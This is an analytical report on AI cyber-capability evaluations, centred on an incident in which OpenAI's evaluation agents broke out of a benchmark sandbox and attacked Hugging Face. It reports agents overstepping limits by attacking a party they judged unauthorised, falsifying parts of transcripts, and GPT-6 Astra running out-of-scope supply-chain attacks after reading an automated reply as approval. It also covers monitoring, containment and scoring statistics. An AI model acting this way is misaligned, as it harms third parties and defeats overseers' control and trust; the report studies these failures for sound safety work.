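| Organisation running the test | OpenAI | The choice of model and safeguards, the network, monitoring, the decision to stop, and harm to outsiders |
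| Contractor | None; OpenAI ran the test itself | The machines it operates, and prompt reports of anything unexpected |
| Host of the answers | Hugging Face | The security of its own systems, and warnings to its users |
| Owner of a public copy | An unnamed Modal customer | Keeping the copy closed to strangers |

The benchmark's designers bear some responsibility here. Predictable flags are a flaw in the benchmark, although METR's account suggests that OpenAI had left the default setting unchanged. Responsibility for the impossible tasks is harder to assign. METR notes that the designers did not intend any tasks to be impossible, and the paper had warned that some bugs might not be exploitable. A designer who gives that warning has done a good part of the job, and the user then has to decide how long to let an agent work on a task that may have no solution.

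When a developer hires a contractor to run a test, the contractor controls the machines, while the developer decides which model to hand over and which protections to remove. Neither can assume that the other has secured the network. It would make sense for the contract to name the person who may stop a run and to require each side to report unexpected behaviour to the other the same day.

The split was similar in AISI's case. Anthropic and OpenAI had trained the models, but AISI had set their internet access, and it accepts in its report that its design choices helped make the behaviour possible.

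Hugging Face was a victim, but its systems had flaws it needed to fix. A host has a duty to its users to prepare for attackers of every kind, including automated ones. That duty doesn't reduce the responsibility of the company whose agents attacked Hugging Face.

Legal responsibility is less settled. Schneier asks why nobody has charged OpenAI under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and compares the incident to the Morris worm, an experimental program that spread out of control in 1988. The worm's author deliberately released it onto other people's machines, whereas OpenAI says no human directed its agents' actions. A court could fairly ask whether that difference should count for much, given that staff had seen warnings and let the evaluations continue.

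### Did the benchmark, the infrastructure or the model fail?

He told Bloomberg that the benchmark team had expected models to look for shortcuts and had built a way to detect them. Earlier cheating had stayed inside the sandbox and the files provided, and he considers the attack on a third party new in scale. He wants better-secured evaluation software and, eventually, "formal guarantees" from developers that an AI can't exploit their software. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program behaves as specified.

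The facts support him on the main point, since the benchmark had a check and OpenAI's version left it out. But the check can only disqualify a result; it could not have kept an agent off the internet. Publishing the check even gave the agents a reason to go further, because they thought a flag alone would not be enough. Formal guarantees might have helped OpenAI, whose agents used previously unknown software flaws, but they would have done little for AISI, whose agents mostly used access they already had.

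Others see an ordinary security failure. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concludes that the lasting lessons are old ones, such as isolating whatever executes code and monitoring the accounts that machines use. The new elements were the attacker's speed and autonomy.

Much evidence supports this view. OpenAI's agents shared a service that let them notice one another. The company's monitors for suspicious reasoning were not running on these evaluations. The evaluations restarted three days after a serious compromise, and the leaders who handled that compromise did not know about the agents' messages. OpenAI says it had tested the sandbox beforehand and that it failed because of unknown flaws. This is a weak defence for a test meant to measure how well the model exploits flaws. It also doesn't explain the decision of 27 June, which was a human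 judgment about an alert that had worked.

Poor infrastructure explains why an attack could succeed, but not why the agents attempted one. *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident* casts doubt on whether the model was following instructions, because ExploitGym's standard prompt limits the agent to one named bug. OpenAI might have changed the prompt, but the agents' own reasoning also suggests that they weren't following instructions. Some of them wrote that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised and then did it. Others read the same messages and refused to take part, so the situation did not force the agents to attack.

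Comparisons between models also suggest that their conduct matters. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, estimates in a summary of the full report that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. An internal model that OpenAI calls highly persistent did most of the rest, on the same infrastructure. The number of agents running each model isn't public, which weakens the comparison. AISI's runs show a similar contrast between Mythos 5 and the other six models.

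OpenAI traces the conduct partly to training, in which agents had sometimes earned rewards for getting round obstacles in unintended ways. It also points to the tasks. None of its models had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898, or 22%, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one:

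(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

Agents also spend longer on hard tasks, and OpenAI found that agents that reasoned longer were more likely to join in. So the 47 probably reflects extra time as well as difficulty. Whichever matters more, testers should expect trouble when they let agents work for days on impossible tasks.

The number of tasks without a correct answer, 198, is also surprisingly low. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of its tasks, or between 269 and 359, have no solution, yet OpenAI's models had produced correct answers for 700. If both figures are right, about 70 to 160 of those answers came from some other bug or from cheating, which OpenAI's scorer would not have caught. The estimate of unsolvable tasks may instead be too high.

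Both the infrastructure and the model failed. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded this was a failure of alignment as much as of security. The distinction makes little difference to who is responsible here, because OpenAI trained the model, built the environment and ran the test.

Testers should fix containment first. They can't make safety depend on a model behaving well, because they are often testing a new model whose behavior nobody knows yet. As AISI writes, "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries". Better training would make such attempts rarer, but among tens of thousands of agents, at least one is still likely to try.

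### What the organisations changed

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked all runs of ExploitGym, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the internal model that led the attack. It now requires stronger isolation for risky workloads and has narrowed their network access, with independent layers of control so that a single failure should not be enough to break containment. It is also training models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken or impossible.

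OpenAI's other main change is that it now requires monitors to read a model's reasoning in every evaluation and every reinforcement-learning run (training by trial and reward) in which a model at or above GPT-5.6 Sol's level has tools. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

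That claim deserves some caution because OpenAI had improved the monitor using what it learned from this incident, so the incident is not an independent test of it. An agent's reasoning can also be uninformative, as AISI found when it studied cheating in its own evaluations. OpenAI's monitors also read the agents' actions, but METR found that agents had falsified small parts of the record in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The 30-minute rule may be the more valuable change, because in June OpenAI had an alert but no rule requiring anyone to act on it.

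AISI now requires evaluators to justify internet access each time, whereas it used to be the default in its cyber ranges. It is adding monitoring that can block an action during a run, and checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. It also said it intended METR to review the incident independently.

Hugging Face closed the flaws the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the exposed credentials, and changed its alerts so that serious ones reach someone within minutes on any day of the week. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the misuse filters blocked them because the filters could not distinguish a defender's questions from an attacker's. They instead used an open-weight model on their own machines, and now advise other defenders to have one ready.

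Public oversight has moved more slowly. On 23 July, two members of the US Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, which cites the incident and would require large developers to be able to throttle their systems, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. METR has asked for more thorough outside investigations of such events. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* explains that these would trace misbehaviour back to the training that produced it and check whether the developer's remedies address the cause. METR and Redwood had no mandate to check whether OpenAI's repairs addressed the cause, so the public has only OpenAI's word that they are sufficient.

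## What a score supports about real-world risk

The attack on Hugging Face gave outsiders rare evidence of what AI agents can do to a real company's defences. Usually they have only a score against a simulated target. Someone who concludes from a model's break-in at a simulated company that criminals will soon use it to break into real ones is making several inferences, some much better supported than others.

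### The inferences between a score and harm

In AISI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the Zero Energy range in all 12 of its runs. The safest conclusion is that the model would usually succeed again on the same simulated network. Each broader conclusion requires an extra assumption: that it could compromise similar simulated networks, that it could compromise real ones, or that attackers will use it to do damage.

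| Conclusion | Extra assumption | Evidence for it | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model would succeed again on this test | The runs are a fair sample and the scorer is right | Repeated runs and checks on the scoring | Testers often do only about ten runs |
| It would succeed on similar tests | The tasks are typical of their kind | The same frontier models do well on several independent benchmarks | There are very few ranges |
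| It would succeed against real targets | Real defences would not stop it | Unknown flaws that models found in real software; the Hugging Face attack | The ranges have no security team |
| Attackers will do harm with it | They can get the model without safeguards, use it well, and act before anyone stops them | Attacks that people carried out with weaker models | Nobody has measured most of these |

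A score may not even predict how a model does on similar tests. Mythos Preview solved expert-level CTF tasks 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, but finished the 32-step range "The Last Ones" in only 3 of 10 attempts. CTF tasks test skills in isolation, so someone who knew only the 73% figure would have expected too much of the model on the range.

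### What ten runs can establish

Three successes in ten attempts is a rate of 30%, but the model's true rate, the one it would reach over a very large number of attempts, could be quite different. A confidence interval gives the true rates that fit the data reasonably well. The Wilson method, which suits small samples, keeps every true rate p for which the observed rate p̂ in n attempts lies within 1.96 standard errors:

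|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

If a model solves 3 of 10 tasks, the 95% Wilson interval for its true success rate runs from about 11% to 60%. A true rate of 5% falls outside the interval because the standard error would then be about 7 percentage points, which puts the observed 30% more than three standard errors away.

A one-sided bound is easier to work out when a model fails or succeeds every time. A model with true success rate p fails ten times in a row with probability (1 − p)^10, which falls to 5% when p reaches 26%, so ten straight failures give a 95% upper bound of 26% on the success rate. The chance of 12 successes in a row is p^12, which is 5% when p is 78%, so 12 straight successes give a 95% lower bound of 78%.

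| Model and range | Successes | True rates that fit (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| GPT-5.5, The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Newer Mythos Preview, The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| Newer Mythos Preview, Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 76% or more (one-sided) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 78% or more (one-sided) |
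| Any model that never succeeds | 0 of 10 | 26% or less (one-sided) |

The newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded on The Last Ones six times and the older version three times, but the two intervals overlap a lot. If the two versions were equally able, and their nine successes had fallen at random among the 20 attempts, the newer version would have had six or more about 18% of the time. AISI still treats the newer version as evidence that a model can become notably more capable without a new release. AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, is better evidence of this, because no model had solved it before.

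More runs would help. A tester needs about 96 runs to estimate a rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 per run on Zero Energy, 96 runs would cost about $16,000, which seems modest for a range that took AISI five months to build, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

These intervals cover only chance variation between runs on a single network, however many runs a tester does. Twelve successes on Zero Energy are repeated measurements of one target. If a tester picked one network at random from a large population and the model compromised it, the tester could claim, by the same calculation and with 95% confidence, only that the model can compromise at least 5% of that population. Nobody picked Zero Energy at random, so success on it doesn't support even that claim about real networks.

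### Why a failure proves less than a success

One legitimate success shows that a model can do a task under the test's conditions, but no number of failures can prove that it is unable to. A model that succeeds on average once in 20 attempts will fail ten in a row about 60% of the time. AISI gave recent models only five attempts at each CTF task, and five failures are consistent with a true success rate as high as 45% on that task. The average over a whole suite is much more precise.

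A model can also fail a test for reasons that have little to do with the ability being tested. AISI built Cooling Tower to test attacks on operational technology, the equipment that controls industrial processes. Mythos Preview failed it in April 2026 because it got stuck on the ordinary IT part of the network. AISI warned that the result did not necessarily show the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. A human partner could have helped it past the IT part, and a later version got through alone.

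Failures also go out of date quickly. Engadget reports that AISI expected no model released in 2026 to solve the Zero Energy range. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, but GPT-6.2 Astra then solved it on its first try. The range's designers misjudged how long it would last, and a company that used Sol's failures to plan its defences for the next year would have done no better.

Failure is informative when the test is easier than the real task. If a model with good tools and a large budget keeps failing against an undefended network, it probably can't defeat a well-defended one on its own. Success against the undefended network is weaker evidence about the defended one. AISI's early ranges were easy in this way, so their omissions matter most when a model succeeds.

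### What the simulated networks leave out

The Last Ones starts after the attacker has gained access to the network. It has no active defenders or defensive tools, and it doesn't penalize an agent for setting off alerts. AISI concluded from Mythos Preview's success only that the model could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems once someone had given it network access.

Zero Energy closed some of these gaps, but Help Net Security lists many that remain. Not all of the remaining gaps make the range easier than a real network. The last column of the table gives a judgment about each difference separately.

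| Zero Energy | A real organisation, by comparison |
|---|---|
| Automated protection on its machines, but no people or AI watching for intruders | Harder to attack, if it has a competent security team |
| A Windows feature that protects stored credentials was off, for technical reasons | Harder, where the feature is on |
| A configuration error let models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer machines | Harder |
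| Security updates from before September 2026 | Harder if it updates promptly, easier if it doesn't |
| A small network with no old, forgotten systems | Probably easier |
| No real users | Probably easier, because an attacker can deceive people |
| No cloud services | Unclear |

Peter Haigh of the NCSC said the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine. He thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of UK company networks on their own. This is consistent with his caution about hardened organisations, because a model can be dangerous to the many organisations with poor security while posing little risk yet to the best-defended ones.

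The lack of a security team matters partly because a slow run can score as well as a fast one. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra both score 100%, but their median runs took 15.4 and 42.6 hours respectively. If defenders had a 5% chance of noticing the intruder in each hour (an invented figure), the chance of going unnoticed for T hours would be 0.95^T. That is about 45% for GPT-6.2 Astra's median run and 11% for GPT-6 Astra's. For GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes, it is 76%. Two models with the same perfect score could therefore pose very different risks to a company that watches its network.

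A real agent's behaviour would also affect its chance of detection. An agent that knew it could be caught might move more slowly and quietly, and might do so well or badly. The models had no reason to try this on the range, so their success there provides little evidence of how well they would do it. Haigh likewise said that the results are no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

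### ExploitGym with the defences on

Rerunning ExploitGym with standard defences turned on gives the most direct measurement of how much they reduce a score. Wang and colleagues report the results for each kind of target.

| Successes, defences off → on | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 | The other four models together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs | 107 → 25 | 71 → 10 | 38 → 2 | 30 → 0 |
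| V8 browser engine | 38 → 17 | 27 → 3 | 15 → 0 | 7 → 0 |
| Linux kernel | 12 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 0 |
| Total | 157 → 45 | 120 → 21 | 54 → 3 | 38 → 0 |
| Share that survived | 29% | 17.5% | 6% | 0% |

These results suggest that no fixed discount can adjust every score for the defences that a test leaves out, because the strongest models kept the largest share of their successes. Assuming the same loss for Mythos Preview as for GPT-5.4 would have led to a prediction of about 9 successes with the defences on, but Mythos Preview had 45. The loss also depended on the target. Mythos Preview kept 45% of its successes in the browser engine and GPT-5.5 kept 11%, but GPT-5.5 did better on the kernel.

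Part of the drop may be due to chance. A model may have solved some of the tasks through a lucky attempt, and it could fail those on a second attempt even without the defences. For instance, if Mythos Preview could repeat 80% of its successes, a rerun without the defences would produce about 126, and the defences would account only for the fall from 126 to 45. Rerunning the same tasks with the defences off would measure the effect of chance directly.

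The reruns could also understate what the models can do against defended software, because they left out every task that a model had failed with the defences off, and the model might solve some of those on a second attempt. The V8 results could overstate it, because those tasks target only the engine, and even a success with the defences on falls short of taking over a complete browser.

### Evidence from real systems

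Finding new flaws in real software is one way to check whether benchmark skills carry over. *CyberGym* reports 34 previously unknown vulnerabilities and 18 incomplete fixes. An agent can't have memorised a flaw that nobody knew about, so these discoveries are strong evidence that the skill is useful outside the benchmark.

The total of 34 doesn't show whether models with higher scores make more discoveries. To test that, researchers would have to give several models the same budget on the same current software and compare each model's score with the number of new flaws it finds. Irregular's FrontierCyber tests come close to this for one pair of models. GPT-6 Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, and Irregular reports that Astra found and exploited several unknown vulnerabilities that Sol had missed. Two models are too few to show how closely scores and discoveries are linked.

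The break-in at Hugging Face was an unplanned test of AI agents against a real company. OpenAI said it released its early findings partly to help people judge what models can now do. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) counts at least three previously unknown vulnerabilities that the agents used across the two companies' systems. It argues that the attack did not show far more ability than benchmarks had detected, because existing results had already led people to expect that frontier models could carry out this kind of attack with their safeguards disabled.

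Its evidence is that separate tests had already shown each of the main skills. GPT-5.6 Sol had found unknown flaws in widely used software during FrontierCyber. Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could consistently take over AISI's simulated corporate network, work that would take human experts several days. On ExploitBench, Mythos had once written a browser exploit more reliable than the best earlier human attempts. Many of these results required a model to chain several exploits, as the agents did in July.

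Epoch AI published this post the day after OpenAI identified its own agents as the attackers, so it was explaining the attack in hindsight. Epoch AI concedes that the details would have been hard to predict. The same analyst wrote *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, which reaches the same conclusion, so the two posts aren't independent support. Still, the benchmark results came before the attack, and they cover most of the technical work the agents had to do.

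However, ExploitGym and ExploitBench score one agent at a time, so neither could have shown what the roughly 700 agents in the attack could achieve together. An unreleased model, more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, also carried out most of the attack. It seems that the incident required no surprising leap in the skill of a single agent, but that nobody had a good estimate of what a large group could do.

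The attack on Hugging Face is the most useful evidence so far on whether results against simulated targets carry over to real ones, because the company had real defences and real staff. But it is a single case, and the public is much more likely to hear about attacks that succeed. Any failures by the same agents against other companies might have left no trace.

### Tendency needs its own test

Epoch AI distinguishes the agents' decision to attack from their ability to do so. AISI later tried to measure GPT-6 Astra's tendency to attack before the model's release. It put the model in a simulation with fake internet targets and watched whether it would launch a supply-chain attack on software outside the scope of its task. Such an attack inserts malicious code into software that other people rely on.

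Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The first two percentages would fit 14 and 3 completed attacks in 48 runs per model. If each model did have 48 runs, the true rates would be about 18–43% for Astra and 2–17% for Sol, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

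These rates still depend on both how often a model attempts an attack and how often its attempts succeed. Astra's rate is about 4.6 times Sol's, but if Astra's attempts were twice as likely to succeed, it would be only about 2.3 times as likely to start an attack. AISI also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activities more often than the other two, which suggests that skill doesn't explain the whole gap. Reporting attempts and completed attacks separately would show how much of the gap comes from tendency and how much from skill.

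The instructions only partly explain the behaviour. After AISI rewrote them to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets. It often sent a request for permission first, which neither of the older models ever did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgment, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The requests are a good sign, but a plain refusal would have better tested whether Astra stops when denied permission.

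According to Help Net Security, AISI's main caveat is that the model may have noticed it was in a simulation. That could have made it attack more freely, if it thought nothing was real, or behave better than usual, if it suspected its conduct was being tested. AISI concludes only that the model might attempt the same thing outside a simulation. The test also ran with OpenAI's cyber filters turned off, which are designed to block this activity.

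OpenAI's own test ranked the models in the opposite order. Gooding reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time in that test, and Astra never did. OpenAI's system card for Astra also describes the model as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. The two tests put the models in different situations and counted different actions, so the results don't necessarily conflict, but they mean that a tendency measured in one setting may not appear in another.

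### From ability to harm

AISI's ranges leave out several obstacles a person would face in using one of these models to do damage. In a statement that Mathur quotes, AISI points out that frontier models have safeguards and monitoring, and that an attacker would have to get into the network and then avoid or outpace its defenders. AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

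Cost doesn't appear to be much of an obstacle. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest solution of Zero Energy used about $50 worth of tokens, so a criminal could afford to try many networks. For now, getting access to a model without safeguards is probably a greater obstacle. However, users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models, and AISI has found that these models are four to six months behind the leading ones. Haigh therefore expects them to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027, according to Help Net Security.

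That forecast depends on the gap staying about the same. AISI had warned that its measurements, which cover progress up to February 2026, could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the later jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI raised the same doubt in July. It reported an estimated lag of four to seven months for one open-weight model, but thought the newest closed models had broken the earlier trend.

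Greater ability can also reduce harm if defenders get it first. Epoch AI expects that the strongest models have so far mainly improved security, and cites a large rise in the number of serious vulnerabilities disclosed and fixed. That rise shows that defenders are finding more flaws, but showing that attacks have become less common would require data on break-ins.

People can also use a model to cause harm before its scores look alarming, because they can make up for what it lacks. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recounts two cases that Anthropic reported in 2025. In one, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort data from 17 organisations in a month. In the other, a Chinese state-sponsored group used AI to carry out 80 to 90% of the tactical work in an espionage campaign. No model had yet finished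 The Last Ones, so a low score on a fully autonomous attack does not show that a model is of no use to attackers.

### Estimating the risk with a Bayesian network

Developers' safety frameworks often skip these inferences. OpenAI's "Critical" level, as Jackson and colleagues summarise it, includes carrying out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy tests something very close to this, but whether success on it counts as evidence of crossing the threshold depends on whether a small simulated network without a security team is "hardened". Meta's framework starts from a harmful outcome, the automated compromise of a company that follows best security practice, and lists the ability to solve complex CTF challenges as the capability that would make this possible. CTF challenges test isolated skills, and the gap between Mythos Preview's CTF and range results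 shows how much such a test can miss.

Jackson and colleagues, at UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, propose a more explicit method, which models AI-enabled cyber risk with a Bayesian network. This is a diagram of uncertain quantities in which arrows connect each quantity to the ones that depend on it. Each quantity has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the quantities it depends on. The network updates all the connected probabilities when new evidence arrives from benchmarks, expert attempts to misuse the AI model, reports of real attacks or human judgment.

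A small example with invented numbers shows how it works. Suppose there is a 30% chance, before any test, that a model could compromise a typical real company. A model with this ability passes a certain range 90% of the time, and a model without it passes 20% of the time, because the range is easier than a real network. If the model passes, Bayes' rule gives the updated chance that it has the ability:

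(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 66%

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a serious attacker gets the model without its safeguards, and a 20% chance that such an attacker does major damage before anyone intervenes. The estimated overall risk is then 0.66 × 0.1 × 0.2, or about 1.3%. The estimate was 0.6% before the test, so the pass roughly doubled it.

The method's main weakness is that a guess about access affects the answer far more than the test does. In this example, if the chance that an attacker gets the model could be anywhere from 1% to 50%, the overall risk could be anywhere from 0.13% to 6.6%. Even the 20% pass rate for models without the ability is hard to estimate, because that requires knowing, independently of the test, which models could compromise real companies.

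The multiplication also treats an attacker's access and success as independent, but they may not be. A group capable enough to steal a model or defeat its filters is probably better than average at using it. A network can represent this with another arrow, but only if someone thinks of the connection and estimates its strength. Attackers also change their methods in response to defences, so probabilities estimated from last year's attacks may be out of date.

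Jackson and colleagues present the method as a practical, but not definitive, way to set better thresholds. Their worked example is phishing, in which attackers trick people into giving up passwords or money. Autonomous attacks on networks would probably be harder to model, because there are fewer past cases to estimate the probabilities from. Even a reliable estimate would not settle how much risk is acceptable.

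The method may be most immediately useful for deciding what to measure next. In the invented example, another hundred runs on the range would barely narrow the final estimate, but a good study of how often attackers get past a model's safeguards could narrow it a great deal.

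## Reporting results so that they are not read as a safety assurance

Developers rarely publish a numerical estimate of cyber risk. They compare test results with a capability threshold and announce a level, such as "High" or "Critical". Most people outside the company hear only the level, and many take it as a statement about how dangerous the product is.

### How OpenAI gets from scores to a level

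OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for matching safeguards to a model's abilities, defines two levels of cyber capability. A model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. It reaches Critical if it can develop exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

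OpenAI's results on CTF challenges rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. The company warned that some upcoming models might reach its High level of cyber capability. It described its next coding model, GPT-5.2-Codex, as very capable in cybersecurity but still below High.

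That changed in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains why. OpenAI had studied past incidents that caused severe harm and concluded that each required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to expand the attack or avoid detection. It matched these skills with three tests, which were professional-level CTF challenges, an in-house cyber range and CVE-Bench, and set a warning score, or "canary threshold", for each test. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three thresholds. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model met the definition of High, but treated it as High because it could no longer rule this out.

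The decision may have depended on a very small difference. GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short on consistency, which OpenAI measures with CVE-Bench, where it scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. OpenAI ran 34 of the 40 tasks three times each, so the gap is about 3 runs in 102, and chance could easily produce it. The two models also tied on the CTF challenges, though the cyber range may have shown a clearer difference. If the decision rested on CVE-Bench, the change of level is weak evidence of how much the model had improved, and "cannot rule out" was a sensible way to handle a noisy score.

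*Cyber Safety*, OpenAI's page for software developers, lists the safeguards that resulted from the new level: training the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, automated monitors, and a rule that sends high-risk traffic to a less capable model.

Astra went through the same process faster. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra met the Critical threshold. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) linked this preliminary evidence, together with the Hugging Face incident, to tighter monitoring and containment during training. The level was therefore already affecting how OpenAI developed its models well before any release. On 1 September, OpenAI stated that Astra meets the Critical threshold, a stronger claim than it had made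 about GPT-5.3-Codex.

Benchmarks alone would have supported that claim only weakly, because OpenAI itself doubted whether Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench was free of contamination. OpenAI also cited tests in which experts set Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra found unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. This result is closer to the definition of Critical than any benchmark score, since the definition concerns unknown flaws in real, well-protected systems. However, it requires "many" such systems, and the public account describes only one browser and one operating system. OpenAI may have unpublished evidence, or it may have interpreted "many" cautiously.

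Two days later OpenAI released the model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra both its first Critical model and the most capable model it has ever broadly deployed. These descriptions are compatible because the level describes what the model can do with the right tools and access, and OpenAI had decided that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release.

### How this compares with industry practice

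The Frontier Model Forum says its members similarly use one assessment to measure capability and another to measure whether the safeguards work. Developers often test a model before adding safeguards, after adding them, and again close to deployment. The Forum suggests testing models on tasks that currently hold attackers back, such as discovering an unknown flaw, writing complex malware or attacking a hardened target alone, and asking whether the model does them significantly better than other available tools.

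OpenAI's decision on Astra fits this account fairly well, because it drew on public and private benchmarks and expert work. OpenAI published much less about whether Astra would help an unskilled attacker. The Forum admits that nobody has settled how to infer risk from test results.

Companies' levels are not interchangeable, even when they share a name. Microsoft and OpenAI both have High and Critical levels, but Microsoft defines its levels mainly by how much the model helps people. A model that gives a low-skilled person meaningful help in finding and exploiting major vulnerabilities would be Critical at Microsoft, but might not be at OpenAI if it couldn't attack hardened systems by itself.

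### Three developers that found little risk

OpenAI was explaining why it had raised a level, whereas Amazon, Meta and Reflection each published a report explaining why a model did not need a higher one. The second kind of explanation is harder to do well because the evidence is mostly tests the model failed.

*Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) found that the model knew a good deal about security but seldom broke into anything. It scored above 85% on general knowledge tests. On Cybench it beat an older Amazon model by 7.5%, which is three tasks if the figure means percentage points, and the gain was mostly on easy challenges. It found the flaw in one challenge but never produced a working exploit, and it missed the flag in another because it got the size of a piece of data wrong.

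The Amazon team treats these failures almost as good behaviour, writing that they suggest the model's capabilities "naturally align with legitimate security education and defensive analysis practices" and that this supports safe and responsible deployment. But failed attempts to write an exploit are evidence only that the model failed, and give no reason to think a more capable successor would stick to defence. Amazon would need a propensity test to show that.

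The report also states that external reviewers agree the model is "safe for public release" under its current safeguards. The two reviewers it names are Nemesys Insights, which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and METR, which covered automated AI research. The report names neither as a reviewer of the cyber results, which a hurried reader could easily miss.

Under Amazon's framework, a model crosses the cyber threshold if it materially helps a "moderately skilled" attacker, someone with roughly an undergraduate's understanding. Krishna and colleagues first restate this as helping a "non-expert", then return to moderately skilled people in their conclusion. A model is more likely to stay below the non-expert version of the threshold, because it is harder to turn a non-expert into a capable attacker.

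Amazon did run the right kind of test for this threshold. On Hack The Box, a platform of practice machines, testers first let the model work alone and later worked alongside it. They found only a marginal improvement, in cloud security, but the report omits the number of testers and tasks. For weapons of mass destruction, by contrast, Amazon commissioned a study with nearly 800 participants. It found a meaningful uplift in the radiological domain, and Amazon added safeguards in response. A cyber study on that scale would be far more convincing than the Cybench scores.

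Meta rated Code World Model a "moderate" cyber risk because it did no better than three other open models. None of the four models took over any of 10 Hack The Box machines, even though the testers told each agent what types of vulnerability were present and supplied the answer to any step it failed. On 12 private exploitation tasks, each model solved one or two. These scores are so close to zero that they could hardly be used to rank the models. The share of intermediate steps each model completed, between 41% and 54%, is more informative.

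Meta lists the limits of its tests, including that it did not test attacks on a full corporate network, the kind of target its first cyber threshold concerns. It therefore relies on an indirect argument that a model without the component skills could not carry out the whole attack.

Meta's main conclusion is about added risk, which is a fair thing to ask about an open model because withholding it would not remove its competitors from the internet. But this approach can miss a gradual rise in risk. If every new open model is slightly better than the last, each developer can truthfully report a small addition while the total grows a great deal. Using a fixed limit as well as a comparison would catch this.

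Meta generalizes too far when it takes the low Cybench scores as showing the "current limitations of frontier LLMs". Its report is dated 11 May 2026, although the Frontier Model Forum had linked to a version of it in February. By May, AISI had already reported that Mythos Preview solved 73% of AISI's expert-level CTF tasks, so Meta's four models no longer represented the frontier.

In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection rates the effect of its open-weight model, Beam, on cyber offence as "Limited". Beam attempted 50 private challenges from Irregular, with up to 1,000 commands for each. It solved 9 of the 14 easy challenges and about half of the 21 medium ones. It solved the second-highest number of the 14 hard challenges among the models compared, but did not solve the one expert challenge. The two best models solved 31 of the 50.

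Reflection concludes that Beam "reliably handles" routine exploitation, which is generous for a model that solved 9 of 14 easy challenges. Most of the other models solved all or nearly all of these, which is odd because Beam was near the top on hard tasks. The cause could be chance, a problem with the scaffold, or refusals, since Reflection trained Beam to refuse some cyber requests and its cyber results don't separate refusals from other failures. Reading the five failed runs would probably show the cause. This matters because Beam is an open-weight model, so users can train refusals away.

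In giving Beam a "Limited" rating, Reflection also considered how little the model adds to existing tools and how much an open release helps defenders. Both are reasonable grounds for a release decision, but they make the rating a poor guide to capability, because a stronger model with larger benefits for defenders might get the same rating. Reflection says that third-party evaluations, where applicable, supported its ratings.

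### Is a high score really necessary?

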